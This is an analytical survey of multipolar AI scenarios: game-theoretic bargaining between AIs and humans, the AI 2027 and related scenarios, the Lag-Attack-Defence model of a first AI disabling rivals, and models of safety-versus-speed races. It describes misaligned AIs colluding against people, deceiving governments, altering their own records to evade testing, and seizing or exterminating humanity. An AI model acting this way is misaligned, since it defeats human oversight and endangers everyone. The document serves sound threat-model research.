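People can easily lose this influence. If the first AI gains only four points at the second's expense, it can win alone, and people's value falls to zero. Adding another AI can have the same effect. With three AIs at 32 each, people's value is zero because any two AIs have a majority without people, while people and one AI have only 36. With four AIs at 24 each, two AIs and people can win together, and people's value rises to one fifth. In these examples, people have influence only when there is an even number of equally matched AIs, and nobody could rely on maintaining that balance.

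Even with strengths of 48, 48 and 4, a Shapley value of one third doesn't guarantee people a third of the prize. The two AIs have 96% of the strength between them, so they can take the whole prize and split it in half. If the prize is 100, people might then offer one AI 60 and keep 40, but the other AI could offer it 70. The bidding has no natural end, because no division is safe from every pair. A safe division would give each pair at least 100, so the three pairs' totals would add up to at least 300. But each party belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only 200. Whoever can close a deal quickly and enforce it has the advantage, which brings back the tribe's problem.

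The two AIs also have more reason to trust each other than people have to trust either of them. If the AIs join forces against people, they remain equally powerful afterwards, so neither can easily cheat the other. If people help one AI defeat the other, the winning AI has at least 48% of the original power and people have 4%. It no longer needs them and can break its promises.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), is more hopeful. Wu expects an AI to block a rival's attempt to exterminate people if the rival would gain more from it than the AI itself would, and thinks people could recover some strength while the AIs were busy with each other. Wu compares people to the fisherman in a Chinese proverb, who catches a snipe and a clam because they are fighting. This might well keep people alive for a time. But an AI that objects to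 its rival's gain may accept a deal that gives it half, and Wu doesn't explain why the AIs would keep fighting once they noticed people recovering.

People's prospects improve considerably if one of the AIs cares about them even slightly. A reader who replied to Ruthenis expected partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around their shared, if limited, concern for humanity, and misaligned AIs to ally against them. The reader compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The three-party example suggests that the concern wouldn't need to be very strong. Suppose an AI values each unit that people receive at a fifth of a unit of its own. Splitting the 100 units evenly with people is then worth 60 to it, 50 from its own share and 10 from theirs. The other AI would have to offer it more than 60 to win it over. An AI that cared about people would also have less reason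 to turn on them after the victory.

But people would have to know which AI to support. A misaligned AI would claim to be the friendly one, and if experts couldn't tell the difference, people might use their 4% to help the wrong side.

The example also treats power as something that adds up like votes, and it assumes that people have enough of it to be worth winning over. Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs of roughly human-level power for this reason. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because a war with ants would do them almost no harm. People can withhold their labor while AIs still depend on them to run power stations and build chips, but once robots do this work, people might have nothing to bargain with, however evenly the AIs are matched.

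### Two scenarios in which AIs make a deal

The best-known story of such a deal is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company keeps using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. The AI secretly builds a successor loyal to itself. By 2028, only a Chinese AI, which is a few months behind and has different misaligned goals, understands what is happening. Such a rival might have exposed the plot, but the two AIs instead agree to support each other against people.

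Each AI then warns its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both gain control of factories and armies as a result. In 2029 the AIs propose peace. The two countries agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish but actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it, much like the merger Dai had described. In 2030, when people get in the way of its expansion, it kills nearly everyone.

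The other ending of *AI 2027* also has a deal between AIs, but people survive it. The Americans slow down and build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of officials and company leaders. The Chinese AI is still misaligned, but weaker and with less computing power, so the American side gets its cooperation in exchange for resources in deep space. The crucial difference is that one of the negotiating AIs serves people, though at first only a small group of them.

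The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which three American companies are about a month apart in AI development. One has a misaligned AI, Agent-4, and another has a mostly aligned one, Elara-3. The government orders the two AIs to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The government eventually shuts Agent-4 down, but by then the Chinese have a stolen copy. Agent-4 helped the thieves because it hoped to gain an ally, and it succeeds in gaining one.

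The two misaligned AIs later threaten war and offer Elara-3 a settlement. They would take three-quarters of space, leaving Elara-3 the remaining quarter and the freedom to act as it chooses on Earth. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, so its strength would justify a larger share. But a war would kill many people, which matters to Elara-3 and not to its opponents. Suppose, using invented figures, that everything at stake is worth 100 and Elara-3's side has a 60% chance of winning, but Elara-3 counts the deaths and other damage as destroying 60 of the 100. It then expects only 24 from war and should accept an offer of 25. Its opponents, with a 40% chance of winning, expect 32 if they count the damage as 20. An aligned rival can represent people's interests in negotiations, but a ruthless opponent can use the rival's concern for people to get better terms.

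These stories are not evidence that AIs would behave this way, because their writers decided what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, found the events of the later scenario "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and admitted that he hadn't previously thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating in such circumstances. Both stories also give AIs abilities that would make a deal much easier. Even so, the AIs in the 2026 scenario aren't entirely sure their new enforcer will carry out the agreement.

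### Wars without limits and competition without end

If AIs can't make deals, the danger to people is that the AIs may fight without restraint. Armies at war sometimes spare cities or refrain from using gas because they expect the enemy to do the same. Goldstein gives an example in which two sides each get a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so too.

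Such limits need something that both sides want to protect. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would have too little in common, since AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own. Two AIs would have plenty in common and might agree to spare each other's datacentres and power supplies. But neither would have a population that an enemy could threaten, so they would have no obvious reason to agree to spare people. They might even find biological weapons attractive, because these would kill people and leave all the machines intact.

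Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion, made about nuclear war, of announcing in advance how each attack would be punished. People could say, for instance, that they would destroy a particular computing cluster for every city an AI attacked. This might deter an AI that had a cluster to lose and believed people could reach it. It would do less to prevent accidental harm, especially if the AIs wanted to attack datacentres in the middle of cities.

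Competition among AIs could displace people even without violence. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will work on AIs as it does on living things. Selection requires only that AIs differ from one another, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs that devote no resources to people could then outgrow the rest, as Millidge fears, and this could begin to matter long before the more generous AIs became a small minority.

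Suppose the two AIs start with 48% of the world's power each, and people keep their 4% share throughout. Whatever an AI reinvests doubles in a year. One AI reinvests everything, while the other sets aside 5% for people each year. After two years, the ruthless AI has just over 50% of the total power and the generous one has about 45.5%. The ruthless AI can now overrule the generous AI and people combined, so the generous AI has lost the contest by setting aside just 5% a year for people.

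The generous AI could avoid this by growing as fast as its rival now and spending its wealth on people later. It would have to keep them alive in the meantime, which might cost very little in a rapidly growing economy, and it would have to still care about them when the time came. Helping people may also help an AI compete while they are still customers, voters and owners, since they can choose which AIs to buy and which to allow. Selection may then favour AIs that people like, although it would also favour those that only seem likeable.

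Goldstein would strengthen these incentives by letting AIs own property, make contracts and perhaps take part in democratic politics, so that they had more to lose from a war with people. This would work only while people had something to trade. In the *AI 2027* ending where everyone dies, one of the last kinds of work still open to people is finding old equipment and selling it to the robots for scrap.

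## Timing models of whether a second AI could arrive soon enough

Two AIs can fight or make a deal only if the second one develops far enough to defend itself. An AI that wants no competitors gains most by acting early, while everyone else's systems are unfinished. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, centres on a small mathematical model of this contest, the Lag-Attack-Defence model. It compares how far behind the second AI is with how long it takes to prepare an attack and a defence.

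### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Each AI goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. In the model, an attack permanently disables any AI without a defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. Call the length of takeoff T, the lag L, the attack time A and the defence time D. The first AI starts its takeoff on day 0, so its attack is ready on day T + A. The second starts on day L and has its defence ready on day L + T + D. The first AI therefore wins if

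T + A < L + T + D.

Both AIs take equally long to take off, so T cancels out and the condition becomes

A < L + D.

The rule favours whoever is ahead, because the second AI has to make up the lag as well as prepare a defence. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AI wins however short the lag is. If the lag is longer than the attack takes to prepare, the first AI wins even against an instant defence. The first AI can also win when its attack takes longer to prepare than either the lag or the defence alone. For example, an attack that takes ten days to prepare succeeds against a lag of eight days and a defence that takes four, because the second AI needs twelve days in total.

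People who can't put numbers on these times may still have a view about their order. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take only days. The first AI wins in four of the six possible orders, those where attack time isn't the longest. If this person gives those four a combined probability of 92%, the first AI's chance of winning is at least 92%, and it could be higher because the first AI also wins some of the cases where attack time is the longest.

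The model gives an exact answer when each time has a probability distribution. The table shows the draft's two numerical examples in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence − attack | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | 0.3% |

The model assumes a normal distribution for each guess, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying within one standard deviation of the guess. If the guesses are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, whether the quantities are added or subtracted. For the 15-day lag, the sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, so the standard deviation of the margin is √19, or about 4.4 days. The expected margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, so the first AI wins only if the guesses are wrong by at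 least 2.75 standard deviations in its favour, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. For the 60-day lag, the second AI would need an error of 17 standard deviations to survive.

The results are clear-cut only because the standard deviations are small. Nobody can predict to within three days how long a superintelligence would need to prepare an attack. Tripling all three standard deviations in the 15-day example would raise the first AI's chance from 0.3% to 18%. The result is also sensitive to the lag. With the original standard deviations, the first AI's chance is 5% at a lag of 20 days, 50% at 27 days and 97% at 35 days.

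Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the odds favour the first AI, partly because attacking a computer system can be easier than defending it. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, the attacker is practically certain to find one that the defender missed. If the chance is 99% for both sides, the attacker still succeeds 63% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 10%. In this example, defence is likely to succeed only when both sides find almost every flaw, so measurements of how well AI finds and fixes flaws matter a good deal for the model.

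The model has had little outside scrutiny. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists no journal for this paper, though it lists one for another paper that Goldstein wrote with Kirk-Giannini. There seems to be no published reply, only comments on the draft. One commenter expected more realistic models to favour the leader even more, because a real leader could use its information and resources in more ways than a single attack.

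Winning this contest is also only a minimum requirement for a counterweight, since the second AI could protect itself without protecting people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model suits conflicts between AIs and people, which they expect to look more like conventional war.

### Whether the first AI would choose to attack

In the basic model the first AI always attacks. A later version has it attack only if it expects to gain more that way than by leaving the second AI alone. If p is its chance of winning, and W, F and N are the values it puts on winning, on a failed attack and on not attacking, it attacks when

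p · W + (1 − p) · F > N, which means p > (N − F) / (W − F).

Suppose the first AI values winning at 100 and leaving the other AI alone at 60. If it values a failed attack at 50, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If it values failure at 0, it needs a chance above 60%. An AI that is 92% sure of winning would hold back only if it valued failure at less than −400. Trade sanctions or retaliation could make failure that bad, but someone has to survive the attack with enough strength to carry them out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to attack unless failure would be very bad for it. They expect the second AI to defend itself in almost every case, because an undefended AI loses everything if attacked.

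The second AI could also attack, but it starts late, so it succeeds only if L + A < D. In the 15-day example, its attack would be ready 45 days after the first AI finished taking off, while the first AI needs only three days to defend itself. In this model, the second AI can survive much more easily than it can threaten the first.

An AI might not know whether it is the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this doubt to make AIs more cautious, since a rival may finish preparing its attack first. How cautious they become depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose each AI thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and an attack succeeds if the attacker is ahead and fails if it is behind. For each AI, winning is worth 100, surviving by defending itself is worth 60, and losing or failing is worth nothing. The table shows one AI's expected payoffs.

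| | The other AI attacks | The other AI defends |
|---|---|---|
| This AI attacks | 50 | 50 |
| This AI defends | 30 | 60 |

Attacking is worth 50 whether the other AI attacks or defends, because it works only if the attacker turns out to be ahead. Defending is worth 60 if the other AI also defends, but only 30 if the other attacks, because an AI that is behind defends too late. Each AI therefore does better by defending only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is less than one-third. An AI that knew it was ahead would attack, so uncertainty about which AI is ahead makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

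Keeping AIs unsure of each other's strength has a drawback, because this uncertainty is one of the main reasons bargaining fails. The draft avoids this problem by assuming that AIs can't make and keep bargains.

When there are more than two AIs, the first has to defeat every rival to be the only one left. If it has a 92% chance against each of five rivals and the contests are independent, its chance of beating all five is 66%. Against ten rivals it is 43%. But the contests might not be independent. If the same attack works on every rival and all of them take equally long to defend themselves, an AI fast enough to beat its closest rival will also beat those further behind, so the extra rivals don't lower its chance of winning.

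Extra rivals help more if each one requires a separate attack. For example, an AI might need seven days for each attack and have five rivals, each 15 days behind and able to prepare a defence in three days. It can disable two of them by day 14, counting from the end of its own takeoff. Its third attack would be ready on day 21, but the other three rivals will be safe by day 18.

### How the speed of takeoff matters

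Because T cancels out, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the length of takeoff has no effect on how many AIs survive. This conclusion assumes that both AIs take equally long, an assumption they say they could relax. If the second AI takes longer, the extra time adds to the lag. In the 15-day example, if the first AI takes off in 100 days and the second takes 115 because it has fewer chips, the effective lag is 30 days, and the first AI's chance of winning rises from 0.3% to 75%. The second AI might instead be faster than the first, if it can copy what worked.

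Takeoff speed can affect the attack time even if both takeoffs are equally long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews Bostrom's classification, in which slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. An AI that went through a fast takeoff would presumably also plan its attacks faster. If both AIs in the 15-day example worked twice as fast, an attack would take 15 days and a defence 1.5. With the lag still at 15 days, the first AI would win, because its attack would finish after 15 days and the second AI's defence after 16.5. Any speed-up of more than 1.8 times would reverse the result if the lag stayed the same.

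An attack that depends on physical experiments can only be sped up so far. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares simulated agents that have to find out which actions work. On an easy task, a superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. With many more false leads, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent slowed down so much. The superintelligent agent needed 13 steps instead of 12. Similar limits would apply to an attack that relied on new weapons and to a physical defence, but a cyberattack might need hardly any experiments.

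A lag of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But Cotra sees a good chance that a company a few months ahead after that speed-up would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other AIs might then be useless for defence against the leader's AI, and people would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

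How much more capable a lead makes the first AI than its rival depends on how quickly capability doubles. The ratio is 2 to the power of (lead ÷ doubling time), so a 12-week lead makes the first AI about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

The basic Lag-Attack-Defence model takes no account of this factor, because a finished defence works against an attacker of any strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a probability could replace this rule, and accept that the shape of takeoff would then matter after all. One of their formulas gives the leader's chance of winning as

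C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m measures how much an advantage counts. The next table uses capability instead of computing power and sets m to 1.

| Time for capability to double | What a 12-week lead is worth | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times | 54% |
| 12 weeks | 2 times | 67% |
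| 4 weeks | 8 times | 89% |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | 98% |

Their other formula uses the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of the ratio. If the leader always has twice the follower's strength while both grow, its chance of winning stays at 67% under the ratio formula but approaches 100% under the difference formula. Nobody knows which formula would better describe a conflict between AIs.

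In Bostrom's example of a lead that grows because progress speeds up, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A competitor six months behind begins doing most of the work of improving itself three months after the leader has reached strong superintelligence.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI takeoff with equations. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months, but the rise from 0.5 to 1 takes only about the last three. A follower that stayed six months behind would trail by 0.06 at the start, 0.20 after a year and 0.71 when the leader finished. The equations' inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements.

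Inventions might follow the same pattern. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a fast view of takeoff, in which AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On the slow view, machines must first automate the physical side of AI production too, so outsiders would see changes in the physical world sooner. Even on this view, the world would be unrecognisable within years. If a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

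### Whether followers would stay as far behind

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once defended a milder version of this view but later found a mistake in the argument.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) made the original argument, drawing on military history. It claimed that several times in the last 300 years, a country with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the rest of the world. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. An AI company could build such a lead by using everyone else's discoveries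 while keeping its own secret.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo admitted confusing a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. A company with 100 secret discoveries is three months ahead of a competitor that gains 400 a year. If public research becomes ten times faster and the competitor gains 4,000 a year, the same 100 secrets put the company only nine days ahead. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each car accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If a strong wind provides most of the acceleration for both, the distance grows only a little and the time between them shrinks.

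Cotra's argument is therefore strongest when the leader's own AIs do most of the research that matters and the results stay inside the company. If most progress comes from work that everyone can use, faster progress shortens the followers' lag behind the leader. The 2021 review still concludes that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate.

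Copying helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake. In Gan's model, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month by copying, and adds the results of its own research. Suppose the leader gains three points a month, the follower's own research adds one, and copying closes a tenth of the gap. The gap then settles at 20 points, because at that size copying adds the other two points a month that the follower needs to match the leader. The follower can overtake only if its own research adds more points a month than the leader gains.

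A follower also has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

The second AI may not have to catch up completely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an AI that could easily overpower opponents equipped with today's AI might have no decisive advantage over an opponent whose AI is only slightly weaker.

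### What would make a lead decisive

Millidge leans towards thinking no AI will get a decisive advantage, because several conditions would have to hold at once. One is that capability would have to double in much less time than the leader's lead over its rivals, so that the leader could go through many rounds of improvement before anyone else began. If each round means training a new model for three to six months, which Millidge considered common in January 2026, a six-month lead allows one or two rounds. An AI that could learn without retraining, or that mainly improved the software around its model, might go through far more.

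To keep its relative advantage, the leader would also need self-improvement to keep producing large enough gains. Suppose capability C grows at the rate Cʳ, and the follower goes through the same growth three months later. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the leader's relative advantage stays constant. If r is ½, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower after one year, but only 1.2 times as capable after three. If r is 2, capability would become infinite at a definite date, so in practice something would have to stop such growth first. The leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower six months before that date and 4 times as capable one month before it.

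Millidge thinks the evidence points to diminishing returns, which correspond to an r below 1. Developers have had to double training resources to get each further improvement of the same size. Chips and power stations also take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI ordering them is. This evidence comes from companies that train one model after another, and Millidge concedes that an AI that improved itself directly might behave differently.

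The leader would then have to turn its intelligence into power before its competitors finished improving their own AIs. Millidge thinks sabotaging their computers would be the quickest way, and that a biological attack on their staff might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or cornering the market would probably take too long if the lead were only months. So in a close race, the competitors' chances of finishing in time would depend a lot on whether they could keep intruders out of their computers.

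### Followers acting together

Millidge thinks AIs could form alliances to contain an early leader, as players do in games like *Civilization*, if several AIs emerge at about the same time and growth isn't extremely fast. Millidge expects these alliances to shift for a while and then settle into blocs of roughly equal strength, as they usually do in such games. However, large human empires suffer from corruption, rebellion and slow communication, while a large AI might have few such problems and so keep growing for longer.

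The number of followers needed to match the leader depends on how quickly capability doubles. If every follower is 12 weeks behind and their strengths simply add up, two followers are enough as long as capability doubles no faster than every 12 weeks. If it doubles every four weeks, it takes eight followers, and if it doubles every two weeks, it takes 64. There are unlikely to be 64 independent developers only 12 weeks behind the leader, so an alliance is a realistic defence against moderately fast growth but not against the fastest.

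The followers also have to agree before the leader attacks. If the second AI in the 15-day example can't defend itself without allies, and an alliance takes two weeks to negotiate, the first AI's chance of winning rises from 0.3% to 68%.

Kokotajlo doubted that rivals could pool their AI research as easily as countries join a trade embargo, because the work depends on a few talented people talking face to face. This obstacle should matter less as AIs do more of the research. It is harder to answer Kokotajlo's other objection, that a successful coalition would become another project that could gain a decisive advantage, and that only a few people might control it.

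### A rival that nobody starts until the first AI exists

Cotra thinks it is difficult to engineer a race in which several companies are always level. If nobody starts on a rival until a general AI exists, the lag includes the time it takes to notice the first AI, decide what to do and build another. Noticing could take a while. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the acceleration might happen inside a laboratory before the AI has much effect on the economy.

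Suppose that noticing and deciding take two months and building takes a year. The first AI then has 14 months to prepare an attack, plus however long the rival needs for its defence. Suppose also that the rival arrives with the abilities the first AI had at the beginning. The first AI will by then be 2.2 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, and over 16,000 times as capable if it doubles every month. Spies might shorten the delay, but Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb.

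A late rival could still arrive in time if something held the first AI back. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, takeoff ends only when an AI is free to act, so an owner who keeps a capable AI locked up for a year gives everyone else a year to catch up. The owner of an obedient AI may also be unwilling to attack, or may need weapons that take years to manufacture. But the owner can also see a rival's crash programme and knows roughly when it will finish.

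Even if an agreement stopped the leader, a rival would need a long time to catch up. In Gan's main scenario, a follower only six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so a country starting from nothing would presumably need longer.

Some of the rival's defences could be built before the rival exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend developing tools that find and fix security flaws automatically, which would shorten the defence time of any AI that used them. But those tools would not shorten the lag between the first AI's arrival and the rival's. If the lag were 14 months, even a rival that could defend itself instantly would survive only if the first AI needed more than 14 months to prepare its attack.

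## Race models of what building a rival does to safety

A rival's builders can catch up sooner by doing less safety work, and the first AI's owner may then cut back too, to stay ahead. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of such races. The models mostly show the downside of having a rival, because they end when somebody wins and leave out anything a second AI might do afterwards.

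### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first general AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

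A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others are doing.

Take five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all of them are completely safe, each has a one in five chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, which is worth 0.005 to it. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk in the fifth of cases where it would have won anyway, but that costs it only 0.002. So it makes the cut, and so do the others. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, and the cuts stop when gain and cost are equal, at

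s = μ / (e · n)

where n is the number of teams. Here s is 2/5, so the winning AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With only two teams, the first cut would gain 0.005 and cost 0.005, so neither team has a reason to make it and the risk is zero. A team with no competitors would also choose complete safety.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

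| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The bottom row is probably closest to a contest between a leader and a counterweight, since each would have some idea of the other's progress. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It will do this if it prefers winning with such a risky AI to letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.9 can keep its safety at 90%. If a government then helps a second laboratory close the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety drops to 20%.

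The danger is smaller when skill matters more than cutting corners. Raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nobody's capability. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and μ is large. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Apart from such cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, which is the opposite of deliberately setting up a second one.

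### A race that a worse disaster doesn't slow

In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated enemy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that teams wouldn't be more careful even if a disaster could be far worse than losing.

Its two players can each deploy a general AI at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AI is worth V, and the player who comes second gets a share S of that. An unsafe one costs both players D. Their payoffs are

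first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the AI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe. Each player loses 400 in a disaster, and the second player gets no share of the AI's value. Going first then has an expected value of 80 − 80 − 10 = −10, while coming second has an expected value of −80, so both players would rather deploy at a loss than let the other do it. They prefer going first once the AI is worth more than 12.5, although the first player only breaks even at 112.5, and the two players together only at 212.5. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the first player's break-even point to 212.5 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged. The paper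 calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this range grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that holds its fire normally survives, because its ability to strike back deters its enemy from attacking. Waiting is then worth about 0, the disaster term no longer cancels, and a first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

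(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is now the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons at once. With the same costs as before, the prize must exceed 112.5 if that chance is 80%, and 3,700 if it is 10%. The paper sees no equivalent in the AI race. If the first AI is aligned, its owner becomes too powerful for the loser to strike back, and if it is misaligned, the loser is ruined anyway.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the first half of this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon expects nuclear powers to still be able to retaliate against a country with general AI, since they can use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably and keep control systems off the internet. That would make coming second much less bad. In the example above, if the second player could count on 40% of the prize,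 players would start wanting to go first at 62.5 instead of 12.5. With a share of 47%, they would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two players combined.

This suggests that the prospect of a counterweight could help before anyone had finished building it. If both sides were confident that the loser's AI would protect the loser's interests, they would have less reason to rush. But they would need that confidence early, while the rival AI was still unfinished and hard to assess.

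People who build a counterweight because they distrust the leader may hurry even more than others. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first seems to cut the risk of losing 400 by ten percentage points, which is worth 40. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would want to go first even if the AI had no other value. Its rival may likewise think its own AI is the safer one. The paper attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

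### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two players and a disaster that harms both, but finds that self-interest can favour a pause. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of losing control of its superintelligence, or pauses, with no such risk. A paused state can still win, so pausing here is more like slow, perfectly safe development than a ban.

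A state's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/σ))

where x is its lead over the other state and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing while the other pauses adds 0.15 to x, and pausing while the other races subtracts 0.15. The state's expected payoff is

P · [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (1 − P) · [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ is the other's, either 0.85 or 1. A safe victory is worth 1, W is how much less a safe defeat is worth, and C is the cost of losing control.

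Suppose two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the other state pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory from 50% to 69.5% but also raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%. Pausing is therefore better if C is above about 1.6, meaning that a disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good. If the other state races, joining in raises the chance of a safe victory from 18.2% to 42.5% and the chance of disaster only from 12.3% to 15%. Pausing is then better only if C is above 8.9.

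When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does. If C is 5, for example, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 20% likely to pause. Both thresholds fall when racing is less likely to decide who wins. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A large gap between the states makes the follower the main obstacle to a pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once C is above 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.6. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other. If C is 5, these unequal states are certain to pause, while equal states might race because each suspects the other will. Building a rival AI that closed the gap could therefore make a race possible where a pause had been certain.

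The two recent models disagree because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In *Strategic Preemption*, holding back doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy an AI that is just as risky. Even the worst disaster therefore gives a player no reason to hold back. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that holds back sometimes wins anyway, and its AI is then safe. Pausing against a racing rival therefore cuts the risk of disaster by 2.7 percentage points, which outweighs the lower chance of winning if the disaster would be bad enough.

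Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on how far the race has gone. When two developers both have a risky AI ready to deploy, one can do little by holding back. Years earlier, restraint can still change which systems people build. A prisoner's dilemma model from RAND, an American research organisation, covers this earlier stage. As *Strategic Preemption* summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

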